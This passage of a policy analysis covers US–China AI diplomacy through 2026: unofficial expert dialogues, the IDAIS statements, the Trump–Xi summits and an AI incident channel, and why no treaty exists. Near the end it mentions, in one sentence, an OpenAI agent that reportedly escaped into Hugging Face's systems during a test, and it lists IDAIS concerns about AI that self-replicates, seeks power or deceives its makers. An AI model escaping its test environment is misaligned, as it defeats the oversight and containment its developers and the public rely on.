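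The 2025 resolution on military AI led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. It was the first UN gathering of its kind, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans make decisions about nuclear weapons, though most of the discussion concerned conventional war. American forces had used an AI system called Maven that spring to help identify targets in Iran. The participants discussed options ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but Russia firmly opposed anything binding and they reached no consensus.

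The nuclear resolution put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. At a separate UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

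## Unofficial dialogues between experts

Seven months before Biden and Xi said in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, American and Chinese experts in an unofficial (Track II) dialogue published the same principle. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run the dialogue since 2019. If such talks lead to official agreements, forecasters should pay close attention to them. Participants often say the talks have this effect, but they are also the source of most of the evidence for it.

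### How an unofficial dialogue works

Universities and think tanks convene most of these dialogues, usually with private money. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks with Tsinghua. The participants are mostly academics, retired officers and former officials, some of whom still have contacts in government. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, led the American team first, followed by Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese team.

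Ideas from these dialogues reach governments mainly through personal contacts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described a separate series of talks on military AI, which held a session in Thailand around the time of the official meeting in Geneva. The American team met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant, a former official, said people like him could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped the Chinese participants did the same.

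Deniability makes it easier to suggest something new. If a serving Chinese general used official talks to propose a limit on autonomous drones, American officials might treat the proposal as China's position and ask for it in writing. If a retired general made the same proposal, the Chinese government could see how the Americans reacted before deciding whether to adopt or disown it.

Private meetings also carry risks. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal capabilities that a government wants to keep secret. A former official told DefenseScoop that he assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because he wanted the Chinese government to hear what they said.

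### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings proposed regular talks to Fu Ying, and the teams first met in Beijing that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that he and his colleagues did so because they feared an arms race driven by misunderstanding. They also hoped that any rules the two countries agreed on would spread to others, as he thought rules on nuclear weapons had done.

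The teams kept their discussions confidential until their leaders described them publicly in December 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) says the teams discussed which targets and training data should be off limits for AI-enabled weapons, how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation, and what part the two countries should play in making international rules. The teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy.

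In the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If one country thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures, it will expect the rival to deploy AI carelessly and may cut corners itself to keep up. A memo showing that the rival does understand them removes that reason to rush.

The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused, so that nobody had to defend their own side. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side.

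The dialogue's most visible product is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which first appeared in August 2024 and which the teams had added to twice by January 2026. Each team writes its own definitions so that readers can compare them. In Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The work is slow, but Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the Thailand talks, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down what they meant.

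*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds of the dialogue by June 2026. Participants have described its progress as limited or uneven. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies centre, said in January 2025 that the experts had built mutual understanding and trust, but that tension between their countries had made progress "to some degree limited". American sanctions made the talks harder. Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for Chinese ones. In July 2026 Hass told Brookings that progress was "very jagged", with sudden advances after some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

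### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China, the United States and other countries. The dialogues deal mainly with loss of control and catastrophic misuse, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua teams began with weapons. Four scientists started the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement, and Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five.

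The first statement in the table comes from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), and the next three come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The London entry comes from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and the dates in that entry come from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

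| Meeting | Date | Other signatories include | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark | Governments should register powerful models, require independent audits and set red lines that trigger a shutdown |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
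| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Hinton, Fu, former Irish president Mary Robinson | States should prepare together for emergencies, require proof of safety and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Fu, Ya-Qin Zhang | States should agree on red lines that others can verify, and developers should design systems to be safe from the start |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Ya-Qin Zhang | States should act together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

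The London demand is narrower and more urgent than the earlier ones. The signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

At both meetings in China, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". None of the five meetings took place in the United States, so the series probably offers more direct access to Chinese officials than to American ones.

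### Company meetings and the number of dialogues

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state institutions, and that governments knew about the meetings. The two sides discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research. The Shaikh Group, which mediates in conflict regions, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

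The absence of Chinese companies was a serious gap, since company staff know most about how their own models behave. The IDAIS meetings later narrowed that gap. The head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, signed the Beijing statement, and Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement. The signatures didn't commit the companies to anything, but they show that some senior staff were willing to endorse the same demands in public.

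Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two focused on the safety of the most advanced models. The number of dialogues between China and the United States alone may be lower, because the count includes other Western countries. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues wrote in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (January 2025) that the number of Track II dialogues had grown since 2023.

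### Did the experts get there first?

People who favour unofficial talks often cite Pugwash, conferences that began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with helping to achieve the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to it. The simplest way to check for a similar influence on AI agreements is to see whether an idea appeared in unofficial texts before official ones.

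| Idea | Unofficial texts | Official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | April 2024: Brookings–Tsinghua | 2022: United States, Britain and France. November 2024: United States and China |
| Warning of AI incidents | September 2024: IDAIS proposes plans for reporting incidents. May 2026: Xiao Qian proposes better US–China communication about major incidents | September 2026: the two governments agree to set up an incident channel |
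| Shared testing of models | September 2024: IDAIS wants countries to recognise each other's safety frameworks. May 2026: Xiao proposes joint discussions on testing | March 2024: a UN resolution that both countries backed covers testing in general. No US–China commitment to shared testing by the end of 2025 |

Participants most often cite the agreement on nuclear weapons. Kahl said he was proud that the two presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in his dialogue had agreed on. But the United States had made a broader commitment with Britain and France in 2022, two years before the dialogue published its version. According to Sullivan, by about November 2023 officials were also already negotiating the sentence that the presidents endorsed in Lima.

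The experts met in private, so they may have reached their agreement much earlier. Nobody has published its date, but it probably came after Fu and Allen's 2020 article, which doesn't mention nuclear launch decisions. Forrest, who funds the dialogue, went further than Kahl and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary can't have started the negotiation, because it came out about nine months after the negotiation began.

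Unofficial proposals on AI incidents clearly came before the official agreement. Xiao made hers shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, and the governments agreed on a channel four months later. The idea wasn't new, though, because governments already had rules for reporting nuclear accidents. Testing is the least encouraging case. In 2020 Allen reported that both teams wanted more testing of military AI, and Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, has since proposed that Chinese and American scientists work out which capabilities to test. More than five years after Allen's report, the two governments had made no joint commitment on testing, despite the agreement among experts.

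### Why coming first isn't enough

Scientists and officials often respond to the same events. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the newest models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Anyone who followed that news might have concluded that the US and China should warn each other of incidents, even without knowing of Xiao or IDAIS.

Experts can also take ideas from governments. Concordia AI records that China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross. The scientists who met in Beijing two months later made red lines their main demand. The Oxford signatories had used the phrase before Li did, so officials and experts may have influenced each other. When former officials consult serving ones before a dialogue, as the American team did before the one in Thailand, some of the ideas they bring may come from the government.

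By the end of 2025, the United States and China had not adopted many of the experts' other proposals, including the five levels of autonomy, the ban on self-replicating AI, and a requirement that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety. If experts make enough proposals, governments will eventually adopt something similar to one of them.

Better evidence of a dialogue's influence would be a distinctive phrase or design that began there and reappeared in an official text. "Human control" is too common a phrase to count, but an unusual definition from the glossary would be a useful clue. A dated memo from a participant to a negotiator, or testimony from officials who had no part in the dialogue, would be better still. Testimony from Chinese officials would be especially useful, since most accounts of the negotiations come from Americans.

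A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the 2023 summit without Track II, because officials first had to become comfortable recommending such a complicated subject to their leaders. China-US Focus also credits unofficial talks with laying a foundation for official ones. Gewirtz attributed Beijing's consent to diplomatic calculation, but both explanations could be true. For now, the most plausible claim is that unofficial talks may have made the subject familiar, while diplomatic calculation determined when the governments took it up.

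By the time of the Geneva meeting, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been talking for almost five years, and a month earlier Brookings had recommended that the governments discuss military AI and threats to critical infrastructure. According to American participants, the Chinese officials quickly turned the discussion to export controls. Any understanding the experts had built doesn't seem to have reached the people who negotiated for China.

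### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics doubt that the Chinese participants can speak freely. Fu was a vice foreign minister and chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, as Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* notes. She also signed three of the IDAIS statements, so the two series agree partly because they involve some of the same people. The Chinese participants in the company talks came from Tsinghua and state institutions.

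This is a good reason not to treat their statements as independent scientific opinion, but a weaker reason to avoid the talks, because only people with access to the Chinese government can carry ideas to it. The American teams also include former officials, though Americans can criticize their own government's policy with much less risk. Chinese experts do disagree publicly on technical questions. In the January 2025 discussion, Lu Chuanying said he didn't expect current methods to produce human-level AI, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming soon.

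The other main objection is that talk replaces action. When Hass raised the general doubt about people outside government, Edelman readily agreed that they "are not the government". He argued that a Track II dialogue should offer better ideas and never claim more access than official talks have. He compared it to a UN cybersecurity expert group he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments could use or ignore.

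Lu's experience of cybersecurity suggests a limit to that comparison. He said that countries had spent a lot of time on rules for responsible behaviour online, but accused each other of breaking them because they had no technology to verify compliance. The same could happen with AI rules drafted by experts in unofficial dialogues, even if the rules are excellent. Lu thought the prospects were better for AI safety because it is more technical and nobody wants AI out of control.

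There is little sign that unofficial talks stopped the governments from acting. Official talks lapsed after Geneva for other reasons, and the experts kept meeting during the gap. Hass's description of jagged progress may be accurate, but it is little help in forecasting, because several fruitless meetings could be followed by a breakthrough or by more fruitless meetings.

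## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026

While scholars and former officials kept meeting, the two governments spent most of Trump's first year back in office negotiating about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs. Trump and Xi then discussed AI at three summits in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The summits produced one short text that both governments published, on a dialogue and an incident channel, and several promises that only one government has announced.

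### What put AI back on the agenda

Analysts who wrote about the revival that spring usually started with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic said that most of the software flaws Mythos had found were still dangerous to reveal. Some had not been fixed, and others were still in the waiting period that researchers observe before publishing a flaw, to give the software's maker time to fix it. Singer wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also found long-missed flaws.

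The US government was particularly worried about banks. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against them on a large scale, and he urged the financial industry to prepare. The warning may help explain why a Treasury secretary led talks on AI, though Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with China, which was probably reason enough. Other governments were also worried. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to every operator of critical information systems and asked their boards to review their defences, Geopolitechs reported.

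Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype, or a pretext for denying China access to the technology. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Beijing summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how their view changed. Beijing began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. She also expected Beijing to speed up its own use of AI agents, which it saw as a chance to leap ahead.

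Lee describes a motive for Beijing that differs from the shared danger most hopeful writers had in mind. Fear of an attack from anywhere gives a government reason to want limits on the most capable models, but a government that fears being the only one without such models also wants access to them. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of the new models. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

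### What people expected before Beijing

On 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the summit's agenda. The Wall Street Journal reported in early May that the AI talks might recur and that Bessent would probably lead the American side. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about this on 7 May, a spokesperson said there was no information available.

On 13 May, the day before the presidents met, Singer wrote that a "previously impossible" conversation could now take place, in which both sides accepted that the most extreme risks were real and that both gained from managing them. He cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks as evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that the results were similar to his own company's.

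Singer wanted the conversation to stay narrow and begin with model testing. He thought the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it before release. But he thought they should not explain how they extract sensitive data from a model, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also thought Washington should refuse to trade advanced chips for Chinese safety promises, and he called a general truce in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable".

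Much of this is advice, but it includes the testable belief that Chinese officials would now discuss the dangers they had dismissed in Geneva. Mehta of CSIS thought the obstacle was in Washington, where formal talks had almost no support.

Geopolitechs wrote that Washington might eventually seek limits on how each country used advanced models, for instance in cyberwarfare, biological weapons research or attacks on civilian infrastructure. It compared them to the understandings on hacking that the two countries reached under President Barack Obama. The article also listed Chinese reasons for caution. Some experts feared that joint testing would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies. Others thought that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to represent developing countries at the United Nations.

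### Beijing: China announces talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, renewed access for American beef, and new boards for trade and investment. It also covers Iran, North Korea and rare earths, but does not mention AI.

China announced the agreement on 19 May, two days after the White House published its list. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily briefing, said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. In Xinhua's account he did not mention risk or safety, though AI was on the agenda because of worry about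 dangerous models.

White House officials went on to hold the talks, so the administration's silence about the agreement doesn't mean that it disputed it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The administration was presenting the trip as good news for farmers and factory workers, so it had little reason to feature talks on AI safety, an idea that some of its senior members had mocked a year earlier.

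In the months that followed, trade negotiators took charge of the AI dialogue. Fudan University, citing Reuters, called this a practical choice because the two trade teams met often and had a stable channel. It expected the dialogue to lean towards trade issues as a result and to make progress on export controls and model governance. In the DigiChina collection, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote that regular negotiations through the new trade and investment boards might not build trust but could make it harder for either side to wreck the truce with a surprise move.

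The arrangement also carries a risk, because a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI dialogue as well.

### New York: the proposal for an alert system

In July, Asia Times (2026) predicted that the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. The dates count against that explanation, because the presidents had agreed in May to hold talks and the US Treasury had raised the subject in April.

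Bessent said in mid-September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks that dealt mostly with trade. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported.

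Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the AI discussion. This was a marked change from Geneva, where Chinese officials quickly raised them. It also counts against Fudan's expectation that the dialogue would advance around export controls, though one weekend of talks is limited evidence.

In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua gave AI a single sentence, reporting only that the teams had held dialogues on the subject. It did not mention an alert system, and Stanciuc noted that China had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese account offered almost no basis for predicting the summit's outcome, but six days later China agreed in writing to a channel.

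### Trump's reluctance to add guardrails

On the morning of 24 September, the day of his White House meeting with Xi, Trump said he did not expect any steps to put guardrails around AI. He wrote that Super Intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

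At the summit, by contrast, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails just after his own officials had held their first AI dialogue with China.

The two American positions can be reconciled. Trump said he objected to slowing down because it would help China catch up, and he wanted to preserve the American lead. He could accept a line for reporting accidents, which doesn't slow research, and still refuse limits on the models themselves. Unlike most forecasters, Trump had the power to make his prediction about guardrails come true. It was correct if "guardrails" means restrictions on development, but wrong if the word also covers an alert system.

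After the summit, Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance, rejecting any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

### Washington: two versions of the same agreement

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, after Xi's visit ended. China published its own list the next day. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the American passage on AI in full. Xinhua carried the Chinese list, where AI is the seventh of eight items.

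| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
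| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for SI incidents | The two countries agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

Apart from the names, the differences are small. Unlike "in November", "by November" would allow a meeting in October. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York talks as the first. The two accounts match closely enough to count as a joint statement by the two leaders, the same level that Biden and Xi reached in Lima.

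Singer had recommended a narrow discussion of extreme risks, but the governments agreed to discuss "risks and benefits", which covers almost any AI topic. That wording suited both governments, since Beijing likes to discuss development and Trump likes to discuss the benefits of American technology. It also means that officials could discuss only topics such as AI in farming, without addressing extreme risks, and still report that the dialogue had taken place.

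The Chinese list ends with an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua did not connect it with AI, but direct communication between the militaries would be useful if an automated system misread a naval exercise as an attack. An AI incident channel run by finance officials might be too slow for a clash at sea.

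### Shenzhen: guardrails and military decisions

Bessent said what he wanted from the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

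Singer had wanted the governments to take up testing first. By November at least one government had adopted this subject from the specialists' list. Bessent didn't necessarily get the idea from Singer, since American experts had suggested it to Chinese colleagues in several unofficial meetings.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement to establish guardrails, and added that the presidents had discussed superintelligence without defining it. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) described only a wish to cooperate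 on rules. The three accounts of his remarks describe different commitments, and no official text settles which one the presidents made.

Even the weakest version is a change from September, when Trump wanted no change on the subject. But at the leaders' summit that same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

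The most striking claim came from Bessent on 20 November, when he had returned to Washington. He told the television channel CNBC that the agreement on military decisions was among the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters report, quoted him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
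- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules would restrict an army differently. If an AI system picked out a single truck and directed a drone to destroy it, with nobody checking the choice, that would break a rule covering "any military decisions". It would probably not break a rule about major actions, because it is one strike on one truck. The strike would also satisfy a rule about who launches an operation if a general had ordered the wider offensive. Bessent didn't explain what "involved" means either, so the pledge has the same gap as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

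Xinhua's carefully worded account of the meeting used "the two sides agreed" for a plan to map out their wider relationship, but presented human control of AI as Xi's own view of what the two countries "should" do. The account did not mention military decisions, guardrails or the dialogue. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

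The presidents are unlikely to have agreed on a promise about all military decisions in a single meeting that also covered trade and Taiwan. The sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate, and the broader promise would affect far more equipment and officers. Bessent may well have summarised a real conversation, since he had travelled to Shenzhen for the summit and Xi's general remark about human control could easily have led to an exchange about weapons.

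Bessent's broadest wording is close to the ban on AI in autonomous weapons that the South China Morning Post predicted in 2023. If China ever confirms that wording in writing, the prediction will look much more accurate than it does now.

### What the governments had done by early December

| Promise | In writing from both governments | From one side only | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
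| Government talks on AI | Yes, since September | In May, China announced them and the White House fact sheet left them out | Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September |
| A further exchange in November | Yes | Nothing | The presidents discussed AI on 19 November; no public report of a separate round between officials |
| Incident channel | Yes, but without details | The United States says it is for prompt warnings of serious incidents | Neither government has named an office or announced a test |
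| Comparing methods of testing models | No | Bessent said he expected it | Nothing public |
| Joint guardrails | No | Trump said that the presidents had agreed on the need for some | Nothing public |
| Humans involved in military decisions | No | Bessent said that the presidents had agreed on it | Nothing public |

The governments kept their promise of an "exchange" in November if the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen counts as one. Yonhap interpreted the phrase that way in September, and Bessent said before the meeting that it would advance the dialogue. But a dialogue on testing methods needs people who test models, and there is no public sign that such people met in November. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen didn't describe the presidents' conversation as a round of the dialogue. The safest conclusion is that AI came up in November as promised, but that nobody has shown that the officials' talks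 continued.

The incident channel was still only a plan shortly before Shenzhen. On 11 November, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on Phoenix TV's coverage, said that Bessent hoped to build the channel together with China. Six days later, EconoTimes still found no public information about who would staff it. Bessent and He are the obvious people to oversee the channel, but it also needs officers on duty at night who can understand a technical message and know whom to wake. Asia Society's argument about Geneva applies here too. If finance officials run the channel without help from an institution that can test models, it may not be much use in an emergency and may not outlast the people who set it up.

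Nobody outside the two governments knows what would trigger a warning. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. For example, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Safety researchers would call that serious, but a security official might see it as a private company's problem that did no damage to the state, and might also prefer not to tell Beijing what the agent could do.

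Most incidents of this kind would begin inside a company. A government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it promptly, so the channel will depend on domestic reporting rules as well as the US–China agreement. The channel might work better for cross-border attacks. If a criminal group used a Chinese model against American banks, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to say quickly that it was not responsible, and the US government would have a reason to listen.

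Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. According to China's September list, each president intends to attend the other's summit. Reuters reports that the meeting will probably have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which may leave little time for AI. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20.

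### A working mechanism, or talk about talks

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was more positive after the New York talks. He thought it significant that both sides had agreed to continue, and said the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Analysts cited by CBS News acknowledged that the Washington summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but considered it important because it had set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. On this view, the modest result is an advantage, because officials who already know each other and how to reach each other are more useful in a crisis than a grand declaration.

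Sceptics can point to how little the governments have specified. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) said that Xi's visit was "marked more by pomp than substance". In May the presidents agreed to hold talks. In September their officials held talks, and the presidents agreed to hold more and to set up a communication channel. After talks in November, the Americans came home with two promises that the Chinese have not published. None of this has required any company in either country to change what it does.

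The two governments achieved more in September than in May, when "talk about talks" was a fair description. Both confirmed that the New York meeting took place, and within a week they had published almost the same text. Under Biden, the two governments never held a second round of talks after Geneva. The Trump administration had shown no interest in the subject a year earlier, but in four months it got at least as far as the Biden administration had.

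"The first working mechanism" is an overstatement, however. The dialogue has met once at official level, which puts it about where the Geneva talks were in May 2024, when observers also expected further meetings. The incident channel would be new, but it does not exist, and it would work only if someone answered it. Neither the dialogue nor the channel tests whether rivals will accept limits on AI. The two governments could easily answer the sceptics by naming an office in each capital and sending a test message between them.

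## Why there is no binding treaty

In early December 2026 there was no public sign that the United States and China had begun to negotiate a treaty on AI. Experts most often cite the difficulty of verification, since neither country wants to keep a promise that the other could secretly break. But the two governments haven't signed a treaty on easier subjects either, including some where cheating would be obvious, so verification can't be the whole explanation.

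### What made past arms control work

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre looked for lessons in more than a century of attempts to limit weapons. They argue that arms control works when countries want it and are able to carry it out. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their arsenals because nuclear weapons, though far more horrible than chemical ones, are also much more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre were writing about military AI, but most of their conditions also apply to limits on the most capable models.

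| Condition | Past case | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon has modest military value | Countries sought to restrict bullets that leave glass shards in the body, which gave armies no unique advantage | Many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare |
| The rule is clear | A ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only projectiles, so Germany released gas from canisters | People disagree about what counts as AI |
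| Countries can obey it | In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, and restraint on bombing cities collapsed | A developer may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it |
| Each side can check the other | American and Soviet intelligence agencies monitored the missile treaties of the 1970s | Software is hard to see and quick to change |
| Few countries need to agree | Two superpowers could settle most Cold War agreements | Two countries lead, but a model spreads quickly once its developer publishes it |

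AI meets most of these conditions poorly. It comes closest to meeting the last one, but only for the training of new models. Lamberth and Scharre noted that free equivalents of two leading American models appeared within 15 months of the originals.

They also found that the legal status of an agreement had little effect on whether it worked. Countries broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement on missile exports has had some success. Governments usually keep agreements because they fear that a rival will respond in kind if they break them. The lack of a binding treaty is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it may seem.

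Lamberth and Scharre suggested starting with rules for uncrewed ships, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Such rules would need little verification, because each navy can watch how the other's vessels behave. The 2026 summits produced no such agreement. The most likely reason is that neither government wanted a treaty enough to work on one. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI as it was.

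Sullivan listed five differences between AI and nuclear weapons that make the old methods harder to use:

- Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count algorithms or discover everything that one can do.
- There is a fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The same AI model can help with medical research and with killing people.
- Nuclear talks dealt mainly with threats between states, while AI talks must also cover terrorists and systems that escape human control.
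- Competing private companies lead AI development in the United States, so more people have to take part.
- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, whereas nuclear negotiators basically knew what a warhead could do.

The threat from terrorists could help diplomacy by giving the two governments a common interest. Sullivan concluded that work should start immediately, because the nuclear agreements took years to devise and decades to maintain.

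### Checking that the other side complies

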